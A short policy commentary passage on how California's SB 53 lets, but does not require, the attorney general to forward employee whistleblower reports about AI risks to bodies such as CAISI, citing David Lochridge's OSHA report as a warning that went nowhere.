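SB 53 lets the attorney general pass an employee's report to the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risk to trade secrets and public safety. A report about a biological weapon could go to CAISI, the federal AI testing body, whose staff are better placed to judge it than the attorney general's. But the attorney general doesn't have to forward it, so a good warning could still get no further than the first office that receives it, as seems to have happened to David Lochridge's at OSHA.
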